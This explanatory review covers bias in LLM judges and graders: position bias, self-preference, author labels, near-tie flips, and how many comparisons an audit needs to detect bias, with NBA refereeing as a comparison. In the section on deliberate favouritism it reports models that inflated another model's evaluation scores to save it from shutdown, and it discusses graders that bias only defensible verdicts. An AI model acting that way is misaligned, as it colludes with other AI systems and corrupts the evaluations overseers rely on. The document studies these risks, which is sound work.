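In *Judging the Judges* (2025), Shi, Ma and colleagues ran this test on 15 LLM judges and collected more than 150,000 judgments. (The gymnastics paper of the same name is unrelated.) The questions came from MT-bench and from DevBench, a set of software design tasks. Each judge compared a model's answer with a fixed reference answer, then saw the same pair in reverse order.

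Position consistency is the share of answer pairs on which the judge reaches the same verdict in both orders. On MT-bench it was 82% for GPT-4 and 57% for the smaller Claude 3 Haiku. The researchers also sent some prompts three times unchanged. GPT-4 gave its most common verdict 97% of the time, so chance explains little of its inconsistency when the order is switched.

To measure the quality gap, Shi and colleagues first calculated how often a model beat the reference:

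win rate = (W + (T + I)/2) / n.

Here W is the number of pairs the model won in both orders, T the number of ties, I the number of pairs whose verdict changed with the order, and n the total. The quality gap is the distance between this win rate and 50%. Consistency was lowest when the win rate was close to 50% and rose towards either extreme. This held for every judge, although individual results were often far from the trend. The quality gap explained about as much of the variation in consistency as the choice of judge did on MT-bench, but on DevBench the choice of judge explained more than six times as much as the quality gap.

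The measure is partly circular, because the quality gap and the consistency come from the same verdicts. Suppose a judge changes its verdict on 60% of pairs when the answers are swapped. Even if one model wins all the other pairs, its win rate is only 40% + 30% = 70%, a gap of 20 points from 50%. The gap can never exceed half the consistency, so a large gap with low consistency is impossible. But a small gap does not require low consistency, since two models could each win half the pairs in both orders. A win rate is also an average over many questions, so two models that are equal on average can still write very unequal answers to a particular question.

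Other studies have measured closeness without using the judge's own verdicts. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* used two sets of answers to the same 650 questions. In the easier set, six models of very different ability wrote the six answers to each question. In the harder set, a single model wrote all six, and scores from a separate reward model confirmed that these were closer in quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent verdicts on 7% of the easier pairs and 25% of the harder ones. For GPT-5-Chat, the figures were 14% and 44%.

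Graduate students who judged a sample of the same material were inconsistent on 14.5% of the easier pairs and 33% of the harder ones. Different people saw the two orders, so some of this inconsistency may reflect disagreement between them rather than position bias.

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, used human ratings to measure the quality gap. In one of their tests, LLM judges compared 200 school texts that teachers had ranked by how easy they were to understand. The table shows how often each judge picked the same text in both presentation orders, for the quarter of pairs the teachers ranked closest together and the quarter they ranked furthest apart.

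| Judge | Consistent on the closest pairs | Consistent on the furthest pairs | Inconsistent pairs on which the judge chose the first text both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 96% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 72% | 90% | 61% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 73% | 97% | 89% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 57% | 96% | 99% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 46% | 100% |

All five judges were much less consistent on close pairs, but a constant bias towards one position could produce this result, so it doesn't show that the bias was stronger on those pairs. Suppose GPT-5.4-mini in effect adds b to its score for whichever text comes first, and its error in estimating the gap between two texts is otherwise the same in both orders. It will then be inconsistent whenever its estimate of the gap, before b is added, lies between −b and b. If the closest pairs are treated as exact ties, an inconsistency of 34% implies that b is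 about 0.44 times the judge's standard error. The same b would make the judge inconsistent on 4% of pairs whose true gap is about 2.1 standard errors, so one constant bias fits both figures in the first row.

The direction of the bias was less stable. When the judges compared student essays instead of school texts, GPT-5.4-mini chose the second text on 97% of its inconsistent pairs. A correction based on one task could therefore worsen the bias on another.

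Inconsistency on close pairs did little damage to the overall rankings. Gemma-3-4B was consistent on only 22% of all pairs of school texts, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano, yet its ranking of the texts matched the teachers' almost as well (a correlation of 0.68 against 0.69). Brocai and Becker ran every pair in both orders, so each text in a pair had the favoured position once. This protects against position bias but not against a bias towards a particular author, which follows the answer in either order.

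### Newer judges and pairs built to tie

Some verdicts would change even if the order of the answers stayed the same. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare 29 closely matched pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its most common verdict for that pair. When the judges scored the answers separately, their average scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 points out of ten for one judge and 0.36 for the other. The order of the answers varied at random between repetitions, so position may account for some of the changes. Still, a judge that has to choose between nearly equal answers will sometimes give inconsistent verdicts, and a swap test should allow for changes that the swap didn't cause.

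*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* measures position bias by swapping the order of the two answers. It also sends each original prompt twice and subtracts the verdict changes that occur without a swap. For five LLM judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, swapping the answers changed at most 6 more verdicts in 100 than repeating the prompt did. For two judges from 2024, the figures were 37 and 21. Position bias is small in the newer judges, at least on this material.

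Position bias persists in typed decision models, a cheaper kind of grader that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. All eight that researchers tested showed it. For one of them, swapping the order of the answers changed an additional 24 in 100 verdicts.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) is less reassuring. It found that MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places. That figure includes any verdicts that would have changed without the swap, and it comes from LLMBar, a benchmark on which the worse answer is often superficially attractive. Among the eight judges tested, the more accurate ones changed fewer verdicts.

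If two answers are identical, any preference between them must be bias. Soumik (2026), in another paper called *Judging the Judges*, gave five LLM judges 50 such pairs and let them declare a tie. Position bias, measured as the share of verdicts for the first answer minus the share for the second, was at most 0.04 for every judge.

That result is less informative about near-ties than it may seem, because a judge can notice that two answers are identical and call a tie. It has no such clue when two different answers are equally good. GPT-4o was one of Soumik's five judges and one of the two 2024 judges strongly affected by swapping in the other study. The two studies may have used different versions of GPT-4o, but their tasks also differed. In the other study, the answers were different and the judge had to choose between them.

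Soumik also built pairs with the same content in two formats, plain prose and Markdown, which adds headings, lists and bold type. The share of verdicts for Markdown exceeded the share for plain prose by 76 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 10 for GPT-4o. Readers might find formatted text more useful, so two people judged 30 of the pairs. They preferred Markdown 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for the four judges other than GPT-4o. Pairs built to tie make a bias easy to see, but they don't show how quickly it fades as the quality gap grows.

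Typed decision models return a probability with each verdict, which shows how close the call was for the model. In most of the tests in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, an irrelevant change to the prompt altered 30% of the verdicts with a probability below 60%, but only 3% of those with a probability above 90%. Each extra ten percentage points roughly halved the odds of a change.

Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone changed even confident verdicts, and so did adding an invented citation to it. The emotional rewriting lowered a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. In the threshold model, this happens when b is larger than most of the quality gaps. But both answers in the emotional-tone test reached the correct result, and the better one was only clearer and more coherent. Emotional language may have made it less clear, in which case the judges were partly reacting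 to a real loss of quality. Some of the invented citations were also implausible, so marking an answer down for one may have been sensible.

### When a judge prefers its own answer

Self-preference is harder to measure than position bias, because a strong model's own answer often deserves to win. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* by using mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks, whose answers a computer can check. They had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven others, showing each pair in both orders without saying which model wrote which answer. They then looked at the questions where only one of the two answers was correct.

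When the strong models preferred their own answers, they were usually right. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to one of these mathematics problems, that answer was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time on the mathematics problems and 73% of the time on the multiple-choice questions. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but when they did make one, they were generally more likely to prefer their own answer.

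Figures like these may not show favouritism, because of how the questions were selected. A model that gets a question wrong probably can't judge answers to it well either, and may find a wrong answer convincing no matter who wrote it. In the threshold model, the judge's error t is large on such questions, so even a right and a wrong answer can be a near-tie for that judge. If the gap between the two answers is only a tenth of the judge's standard error, an unbiased judge will vote for its own wrong answer 46% of the time.

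Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested how much of the apparent favouritism has this innocent explanation. They started with questions on which the judge had given a wrong or inferior answer and a reference model had given a better one. They recorded the probability that the judge voted for its own answer. Then they replaced that answer with a stand-in, an answer from a different model that had also done worse than the reference, and asked the judge to compare the stand-in with the same reference. The estimate of self-preference is

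probability of a vote for its own answer − probability of a vote for the stand-in.

If a judge votes for its own wrong answers 50% of the time and for other models' wrong answers 45% of the time, only the difference of five percentage points can be due to authorship.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this comparison to the set-ups of four earlier studies, using 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 pairs of answers. On average, the judges' uncertainty explained 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. About half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. In 44% of the experiments, self-preference disappeared or turned negative (the judge preferred the stand-in to its own answer).

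These averages cover very different judges. The table gives some examples, with the stand-in figures worked out by subtraction.

| Judge and task | Votes for its own inferior answer | Votes for the stand-in | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, multiple-choice questions | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, following instructions | 43.5% | 20.6% | 22.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 |
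| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple-choice questions | 35.5% | 35.2% | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, multiple-choice questions | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

When judging news summaries, GPT-4 voted for other models' inferior summaries even more often than for its own, which it chose almost half the time. Its votes for its own inferior summaries are therefore not evidence of the strong self-preference they seemed to show. Llama-3.1-8B treated its own wrong answers almost the same as other models' wrong answers.

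Some larger models still showed a real preference for their own answers. Qwen2.5-72B favoured its own by 10 to 20 percentage points on all three kinds of checkable task. Each result was statistically significant, although the one for mathematics rests on only 20 questions. In the threshold model, the 20-point preference in mathematics corresponds to a bias of about half the judge's standard error, which would give its own answer a 69% chance of winning an exact tie.

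The method depends on the stand-ins being about as bad as the judge's own answers. The researchers knew only that both had done worse than the same reference, and on open-ended tasks other AI models did the ranking. A judge may also reject a stand-in because of a mistaken belief rather than a preference for its own work. If it wrongly believes the answer is B, it will tend to vote for any answer that says B, including its own, and may reject a stand-in that says C. To check this, Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only stand-ins that made the same mistake as the judge. The results were similar but less precise.

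On questions a judge had got wrong, its votes were about as uncertain when it compared a stand-in with the reference as when it compared its own answer. This supports the view that most of the poor verdicts came from the difficulty of the question rather than from who wrote the answer.

The two studies had different results on whether reasoning reduces judges' preference for their own answers. Chen and colleagues found that judges preferred their own wrong answers less often when they wrote out a long chain of reasoning before the verdict. In the other study, which used stand-ins as the comparison, the effect was inconsistent, and Qwen models tended to favour themselves more after reasoning. Reasoning may help a judge notice errors in general without making it any fairer to other authors.

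Neither study sorted pairs of answers by how close they were in quality, so neither can show directly whether the remaining self-preference is concentrated in near-ties. The stand-in comparison does show that apparent bias on hard cases is weak evidence of actual bias, because uncertainty alone can produce the same pattern.

### When the judge is told who wrote the answer

An AI judge can recognise its own writing, or like the style it was trained to produce. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed style from the comparison by having models select story elements instead of writing stories. They gave ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the same list of 200 one-sentence elements and asked each to choose the 20 most useful for a single story. Each model did this 30 times. The same models then scored the selections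 from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence.

Without labels, seven of the ten judges scored their own selections higher on average than the other judges' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly all the other judges rated its selections highly too. After the researchers excluded two judges whose scores hardly varied and adjusted for the quality of the selections and how harshly each judge scored, the average self-preference was 0.003 points, effectively zero. Individual judges still differed considerably, so this average doesn't mean that every judge was neutral.

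The second experiment used selections that a judge had scored almost equally when they had no labels. The prompt then described each selection as either the judge's own or another language model's, sometimes falsely. Selections described as the judge's own averaged about 4.9, and those attributed to another model averaged about 4.5. The true source made no significant difference. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label.

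The matched selections could differ by at most 0.25 points in the judge's earlier scores, so a label worth 0.4 points would often decide which one came out ahead. This shows that labels can decide near-ties. But the experiment did not include selections of clearly unequal quality, so it can't show whether judges give labels more weight when the choice is close.

Hiding the author's name may leave some kinds of favouritism in place. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes research that found judges favouring models from their own family, such as an older version from the same developer. Among these studies, Spiliopoulou and colleagues found this bias after adjusting for the quality of the answers, and Pombal and colleagues found it even when the judge graded against a list of specific criteria. A developer who replaces a self-grading model with another from the same family may therefore keep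 part of the bias.

### Favouritism on purpose

These experiments are mostly about unintended bias. In the swap and stand-in tests, the prompt gave the judges no instruction or incentive to help one side. The results are consistent with a constant bias, but the experiments don't test whether a model deliberately favouring one side would do so only when nobody could prove the verdict wrong.

Good results on the existing tests would not rule that out. A judge that always favours the same author will pick that author's answer whichever answer is shown first, so it can have perfect position consistency. Tests with known answers separate deserved from undeserved preference well, but they leave the judge very little discretion. A model that favoured its own side only on matters of opinion could look fair on mathematics problems and biased on essays. But a constant bias could produce a similar contrast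 if mathematics is much easier for the judge to grade, so that pattern would not show that the bias was intentional.

Some evidence suggests that models will help another model when the stakes are high. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) describes an experiment on seven leading models in which some inflated another model's evaluation scores to save it from shutdown, although nobody had told them to. This is closer to deliberate favouritism than a preference for the first answer or for Markdown is. Whether models do this only when they could defend the score is a separate question.

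To study this, researchers could extend the experiment with labels by attaching the same labels to pairs with small and large quality gaps, and varying whether a low score has consequences for the model being evaluated. If the labels moved scores by the same number of points throughout, a constant bias would be enough to explain the results. If the labels moved scores more when the consequences were serious, but only on pairs where either verdict was defensible, the judge would be behaving more like the calculating referee.

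## How many outcomes can a biased AI grader change through near-ties?

Suppose an AI grader compares many pairs of answers, each with one answer from a favoured author and one from somebody else. The quality gap d follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s, so neither side writes better answers on average. The grader measures every gap exactly but adds a constant bias b of 0.1s to the favoured side, as in the threshold model. These values are invented, but measurements from real graders can replace some of them.

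### Many flips, little lost quality

The favoured answer wins whenever d is greater than −b, which has probability Φ(b/s). If b = 0.1s, this probability is Φ(0.1), or 54%, compared with 50% without bias. The four extra wins in every hundred comparisons are flips, in which the favoured answer was worse by less than 0.1s. A grader with this bias would flip about 40,000 outcomes in a million comparisons.

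The loss from each flip is the gap between the two answers. The normal curve is almost flat near its centre, so the gaps in flipped comparisons are spread almost evenly from 0 to 0.1s and average about 0.05s. Since 4% of comparisons flip, the average loss is about 0.002s per comparison. The exact formula is s × (φ(0) − φ(b/s)), where φ is the height of the standard normal curve.

That loss is tiny compared with what grading gains. A coin toss picks the better answer half the time, so the average quality of its picks is midway between the two answers. A perfect grader always picks the better answer, which is half the gap above that midpoint. The gap averages about 0.8s, so perfect grading gains about 0.4s over a coin toss. The bias reduces that gain by 0.002s, or about 0.5%.

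For a bias of any size, the share of the gain that the grader gives up is 1 − exp(−b²/2s²).

| Bias (b) | Favoured side wins | Share of the gain from grading lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05s | 52.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.1s | 54.0% | 0.5% |
| 0.2s | 57.9% | 2.0% |
| 0.5s | 69.1% | 11.8% |
| s | 84.1% | 39.3% |

As long as the bias b is small, the number of outcomes it changes grows in proportion to b, but the total loss of quality grows with b squared. This is because doubling the bias doubles both the number of changed outcomes and the average quality lost in each.

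A bias of 0.1s is plausible. For the newest LLM judges, swapping the order of two answers changed at most 6 more verdicts in 100 than repeating the same prompt did. If the answers were evenly matched on average, a position bias that raised the win rate of the favored position from 50% to 53% would cause roughly 6 extra changes in 100.

### When the small loss is reassuring

A developer can probably accept losing 0.5% of the benefit if they use the grader only to pick good answers and their measure of quality covers everything that matters. It makes little difference which of two almost equally good answers a user sees.

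The small loss in quality is less reassuring if the favoured answers share a property that the measure leaves out, such as who produced them. If the grader favours its own developer's models, that developer wins 54% of even contests, and its rivals lose customers or prestige even though users hardly notice a drop in quality.

It may also be a hidden flaw. Suppose every favoured answer is a program with a security weakness that the grader doesn't check for, and that each weakness does 5s of harm. The bias puts four more of these programs into use per hundred comparisons, which adds an average loss of 0.2s per comparison. That is a hundred times the measured loss and half of what perfect grading gains.

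An average can also miss individual taste. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) uses votes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, to estimate what different users value. It then simulates systems that choose among ten models' answers. A system that used only the prompt beat the best single model 54% of the time, while one that also used the user's tastes beat it 65% of the time. Two answers that are nearly tied for the average user can therefore be clearly unequal for a particular one, and a flip may leave that user worse off by much more than 0.1s.

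### How often AI answers are nearly tied

Arena users can also declare a tie or reject both answers. Fradkin and colleagues analysed 128,317 votes from 2024 and 2025, of which 17% were ties and 15% rejected both answers. Leaving out the rejections, about one vote in five was a tie. If perceived gaps follow a normal distribution, users called a tie when the gap was less than about a quarter of a standard deviation. A bias of 0.1 standard deviations is well below that, so many users would not notice that a flipped verdict was wrong. If a grader awarded all of these ties to one side and otherwise judged fairly, that side would get 60% of the wins.

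People also disagree about which answer is better. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses human judgments of 1,814 comparisons from MT-bench, and the annotators were unanimous on only 1,132 of them. In the other 38%, whichever answer a biased grader favored, at least one annotator preferred it too or saw no difference.

Ties are more common between related models. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.8 million Arena votes from 2023 and 2024. Voters called a tie in 44% of comparisons between versions of the same model and in 35% of comparisons between unrelated models. Both rates are higher than 17%, probably because they include votes that rejected both answers. Developers often need to compare two versions of a model to decide whether the new one is better.

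When voters did pick a winner between two versions, however, they agreed with one another more than the models' results against other opponents would predict. The log-odds of a win were 1.37 times as large as expected. Bakshi and colleagues suggest that near-copies share most of their quirks, so the comparison depends on the few details that differ. If so, some of the random variation cancels out, which the simple model doesn't account for. A bias that still favoured one version, perhaps because the prompt named them, would then have more influence. With 1.37 times less variation, a bias that gave one version 54% of wins would instead give it about 55.5%. A bias towards a style that both versions share would have no effect.

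Whole models can also be nearly tied. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, looked for pairs where neither model won more than 60% of the votes that named a winner. Only 6 of 34 heavily compared pairs from Arena's early data were that close, and in the typical pair the better model won about 82% of those votes. In a 2025 data set of coding tasks, 27 of 66 pairs were that close, but some had as few as ten votes, too few for a reliable win rate.

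If two models are tied overall, a small bias would flip only some of the comparisons between them, mostly on questions where both do about equally well. Fradkin and colleagues had an AI model score each answer for accuracy, and differences between the models' averages explained only 9% of the variation in scores. Some of the rest arises because certain prompts are harder for every model. Accuracy alone often can't separate the answers, since 40% of them received the top score.

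### From flipped verdicts to rankings

The best models are now so close in rating that a small bias could reorder them. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) rated its top model 1,527, the second 1,520 and the tenth 1,501. On the usual scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so with a 7-point lead the top model wins 51% of comparisons against the second. If an AI grader replaced Arena's voters, a bias of about 0.025s would erase that lead. A bias of 0.1s is worth about 28 points, which could lift the tenth model past the first. On software and IT questions, the top two were one point apart.

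The gaps between the top two models are smaller than the uncertainty in their ratings. A slightly earlier version of Arena's leaderboard listed the leader at 1,526, give or take 10 points, and the runner-up at 1,522, give or take 5. A reversal at the top would therefore not prove bias. It would also matter little to users, because the two models are almost equally good, but the developer in first place gets the publicity.

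Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for the smallest set of verdicts whose removal would change a ranking's leader. Removing two votes was enough in a set of 57,477 human votes from Arena, and removing nine was enough in a set of 49,938 verdicts by LLM judges. MT-bench was more robust, since changing its leader required removing 40 of 2,400 LLM verdicts. Sports rankings built with the same method also varied in robustness, from 17 of 109,892 games in the NBA to 6 of 278 matches in men's tennis.

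A bias that works through near-ties would need to change more verdicts than this, because each ordinary flip would have less influence on the ranking. Huang and colleagues deliberately chose the most influential verdicts. The two human votes were surprise defeats of the second-placed model by models ranked 43rd and 45th, and a grader that was biased only in close comparisons would probably not have changed them.

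*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that self-preference moved models' scores by up to 10 points on HealthBench, which checks medical chat answers against thousands of yes-or-no criteria. GPT-5 gave itself about 4 points more than a panel of five other judges did. The bias was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on criteria about accuracy, which fits the idea that graders are more biased where they have more discretion. However, the panel's majority vote was only a stand-in for the correct grades.

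### More candidates make closer contests

Systems that generate many candidate answers and keep the best one create close contests among the top candidates. If each candidate's quality has standard deviation σ, the gap between two candidates has standard deviation s = 1.41σ, so the bias of 0.1s equals 0.14σ. In the table, this bias stays fixed and half of the candidates belong to the favoured type.

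| Candidates | Expected gap between the best two | Favoured type wins | Share of the gain from grading lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13σ | 54% | 0.50% |
| 10 | 0.54σ | 56% | 0.28% |
| 100 | 0.36σ | 59% | 0.25% |

With 100 candidates, the bias changes the type of the winner more than twice as often as with two. But it reduces the gain in quality by a smaller share, because choosing the best of 100 improves on a random pick much more than choosing the better of two does. A developer who watched only the quality of the chosen answers would have even less reason to suspect a bias.

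Coarse scores can enlarge the effect much more. The GPT-5 judge in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* gave equal scores to 67% of pairs, while the reference labels tied only 16%, so most of the judge's ties were between responses of unequal quality. If the selection software broke every tie in favour of one type, that type would win all of the tied pairs and half of the rest, or 83% in total. This would not lower quality compared with breaking ties at random, provided neither type was better on average.

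When the judge had to compare the tied answers directly, it chose the one with the better reference label 78.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues also found differences between tied answers, without asking the judge a second question. On a scale from 1 to 9, GPT-4o gave both answers the same score in 17% of pairs, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in 35%. A language model assigns a probability to every possible score, and averaging the scores weighted by those probabilities picked the right answer in about 70% of the tied pairs. A grader's ties can therefore hide real differences, and breaking them at random discards that information.

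### Repeated selection

A small advantage can grow when the winners of one round supply the candidates for the next. Suppose half of the candidates are of the favoured type, and each round multiplies that type's odds by 0.54/0.46, or about 1.17. After ten rounds the odds are about 5 to 1, so the favoured type makes up 83% of the candidates.

This calculation assumes that each type passes on its defining property, that the bias and the spread of quality stay the same, and that neither type is better on average. It also assumes that each type grows in proportion to its share multiplied by its win rate against the other type. Other ways of selecting are slower. If a developer pairs candidates at random and keeps the winners, many pairs contain two candidates of the same type, so the bias can't affect which type wins. The favoured type's share then rises to only 52% after one round and 69% after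 ten, and takes about twenty rounds to reach 83%.

The favoured type loses its advantage if it is worse on average by more than the bias, b. If it is worse by m on average, it wins Φ((b − m)/s) of its comparisons with the other type, which is below 50% when m is greater than b. With a bias of 0.1s, a type that is 0.05s worse would still spread, though more slowly, but one that is 0.2s worse would die out.

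Experiments show that a model trained on a biased grader's labels can pick up the grader's biases. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) trained versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 on pairs of answers that a reward model had labelled as better or worse. The example answers became longer, with more bold text and more paragraphs. Correcting the reward model's biases first made these changes much smaller. Gemma 2's example answer grew from five paragraphs to six, and Llama 3's kept the same number of paragraphs.

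These individual examples cover a single round of training and don't show how much of the change came from near-ties. Pombal and colleagues warn that self-preference could create a feedback loop in models that improve themselves using their own verdicts, but did not test this. The ten-round figure is therefore a calculation of what could happen.

### What keeps the number of flips down

A small bias changes few outcomes when the quality gap is large. In *DSArena* (2026), where people compared AI agents on data-science tasks, Claude Opus 5 won 88.5% of its comparisons and led GPT-5.6 Sol by 133 rating points. That lead implies Claude Opus 5 would win about 68% of direct comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol. A bias of 0.1s in favour of GPT-5.6 Sol would lower this to about 65%, and the ranking would stay the same.

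A grader's own errors also reduce the effect of a constant bias. If its errors have standard deviation t, the favoured side wins with probability Φ(b/√(s² + t²)) when the two sides are equal on average. When the GPT-5 judge compared answers directly, its choice matched the reference label on 81% of the pairs where both gave a winner. In this model, that accuracy implies a t of about 0.68s. The bias of 0.1s then gives the favoured side 53.3% of wins instead of 54%. The errors alone remove 17% of the gain from perfect grading, and the bias removes another 0.3%, so the bias would be hard to notice from overall accuracy.

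Some measured biases are larger than this. Qwen2.5-72B's preference for its own mathematics answers was about half its standard error. A judge with that preference and a t of 0.68s would choose its own answers over equally good rivals 61% of the time. The 61% figure combines measurements from two judges, so it is only a rough guide.

Random errors reduce the effect of a grader's bias on individual comparisons more than on rankings, because random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of verdicts and a shared bias does not. If the bias comes from the grader's expectations, larger errors make it stronger.

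A grader has the least discretion when a computer can check the answers. If a program tests every answer and rejects those that fail, bias can matter only among the answers that pass. But many may pass, and they can still differ in other ways. In the 2025 coding data that Lee analysed, people could run each program before voting, yet two-fifths of the model pairs were still close. Lee points out that these voters may also have cared about readability, efficiency and the user interface.

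The program also has to make the decision itself. Pombal and colleagues asked LLM judges whether code would pass particular tests, which running the tests would have settled in every case, and compared the verdicts with the real results. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time. But on tests that the code failed, it was 20 times as likely to predict a pass for its own code as for an unrelated model's. Part of this difference may be honest error rather than self-preference.

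## How many cases does it take to detect the bias?

Proving that one verdict was a flip is much harder than showing that a grader's verdicts lean towards one side. In the running example, a grader adds 0.1s to the favoured side's merit, where s is the standard deviation of the quality gaps, and that side wins 54% of comparisons instead of 50%. Four of every 54 wins are flips, so calling a randomly chosen win a flip would be wrong about 93% of the time. Even a clearly mistaken verdict proves little, because unbiased graders make mistakes too. But a fair grader would be very unlikely to give one side 54% of several thousand evenly matched comparisons.

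### Calculating the sample size

Over n comparisons, a fair grader's win rate for either side varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. The usual test raises an alarm when the win rate is more than 1.96 standard deviations from 50% in either direction, which happens to a fair grader 5% of the time. To catch a biased grader 80% of the time, its expected win rate has to lie another 0.84 standard deviations past that line. If δ is the expected excess over 50%, then δ must equal 2.8 × 0.5/√n, which gives

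n = (1.4/δ)².

For a win rate of 54%, δ is 0.04 and n is 35², or 1,225. About 49 of those verdicts would be flips, but the auditor could not tell from the test which ones. If the excess were two points instead of four, n would quadruple to 4,900. A grader's own errors also raise n. With the error of 0.68s estimated earlier for one LLM judge, the favoured side wins only 53.3% of the time, and the auditor needs about 1,800 comparisons.

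If the grader makes no random errors, every flip in the example has a gap under 0.1s, so pairs with large gaps only add noise. Suppose an auditor can pick out the pairs with gaps under 0.5s in either direction, which are 38.3% of the total. The favoured side wins those in which its answer is between 0.1s worse and 0.5s better, which are 23.1% of all pairs. So it wins 23.1/38.3, or about 60%, of the selected pairs. Now δ is 0.1 and n is 14², or 196. To find 196 such pairs, the auditor has to collect about 510 pairs in total.

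This assumes the auditor measures every gap exactly. If the measure is imperfect, the selection will include some wide gaps and miss some near-ties.

| Standard error of the auditor's measure | Favoured side's wins among selected pairs | Selected pairs needed | Pairs to collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 196 | 510 |
| 0.5s | 57.8% | 320 | 920 |
| s | 55.5% | 650 | 2,300 |

Once the auditor's error exceeds about 0.6s, selecting near-ties requires collecting more pairs than using all the pairs would. The grader's errors also reduce the gain, because they spread the flips over a wider range of gaps. With a grader error of 0.68s and a perfect auditor, the favoured side wins 55.4% of the selected pairs. The auditor then needs about 680 selected pairs, which requires collecting about 1,770, hardly fewer than the 1,800 needed without selection.

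The auditor also can't use the grader's hesitation to find near-ties. A biased grader hesitates most when the favoured answer is worse by b, because the bias cancels the difference in merit. On those pairs the favoured answer wins about half the time, so the grader looks fair.

### What would a fair grader have decided?

These calculations assume that a fair grader would give each side 50%. If the favoured side's answers were better by 0.1s on average, a fair grader would also give that side 54%. More data would make the 54% estimate more precise but wouldn't show whether bias caused it. For that, the auditor needs a baseline, the result an unbiased grader would have produced on the same cases.

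In sport, the near-random assignment of officials can provide a baseline. Mocan and Osborne-Christenson (2022), in *In-Group Favoritism and Peer Effects in Wrongful Acquittals*, checked how the NBA assigned referees before comparing how they treated players of their own and other races. The league limits how often a referee sees the same team and city, so the assignments aren't fully random, but they appear unrelated to race. In 2019, Black players played 82% to 84% of the minutes whether the three-person crew had no white referees or three.

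Comparing referees with one another can't detect a bias that all of them share. If every referee favoured star players equally, the comparison would show no difference between them. Comparing a gymnastics judge with the rest of the panel has the same weakness. Ball tracking avoids this problem because the baseline doesn't come from officials, but it works only where the rule depends on a measurable location. Deciding whether contact between two basketball players was a foul takes judgement, so someone has to review the video.

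### The NBA's Last Two Minute reports

Since March 2015, the NBA has published reports on the refereeing in the last two minutes of close games. League staff grade every call as correct or incorrect, and do the same for the non-calls (incidents in which the referee let play continue) that they consider material.

*Missed Fouls under Selective Review* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) examined the reports on 223 games from the first half of the 2015/16 season. Excluding some special kinds of foul, the reports listed 591 correct foul calls, 47 incorrect calls, 170 missed fouls and 1,475 correct non-calls. Referees called 591 of the 761 listed fouls, or 78%. This percentage is a maximum because reviewers may have left out some missed fouls. If they listed only 60% of them, the true share would be 68%.

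Those games contain 217 errors. By the formula above, that is enough to detect a split of about 60–40 between the two sides, but usually not a smaller imbalance. Pelechrinis (2022), in *Implicit Biases in Refereeing*, pooled eight seasons with about 1,600 errors involving fouls, plus errors involving other violations. He subtracted the number of errors that hurt the home team from the number that helped it. To see how much of the difference could be luck, he simulated the decisions using the error rate for each type of violation.

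Home teams benefited from about 146 more decisions than the simulation predicted. The excess was proportionally larger in the playoffs and almost disappeared from 2020 to 2022. Arenas were empty for part of that period, but the league had also begun letting coaches challenge one call per game, so the cause is uncertain. The overall home advantage seems to conflict with Gong's finding of no home bias in incorrect calls, possibly because Pelechrinis also counted missed violations, which are much more common. Guan and Zhou also detected no home-court difference, though they had far fewer games.

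For Mocan and Osborne-Christenson's study, research assistants watched videos to identify which referee was responsible for each of 15,978 decisions from 2015 to 2019. Referees showed no favouritism towards players of their own race in foul calls, correct or incorrect, but they did in missed fouls, which didn't reduce their chances of working in the playoffs. Black referees favoured Black players unless both of their colleagues were white, while white referees favoured white players only when both colleagues were Black. These results about colleagues' race need more data, because the sample contains only about 200 missed fouls by white players, and dividing them by the race of three referees leaves small groups.

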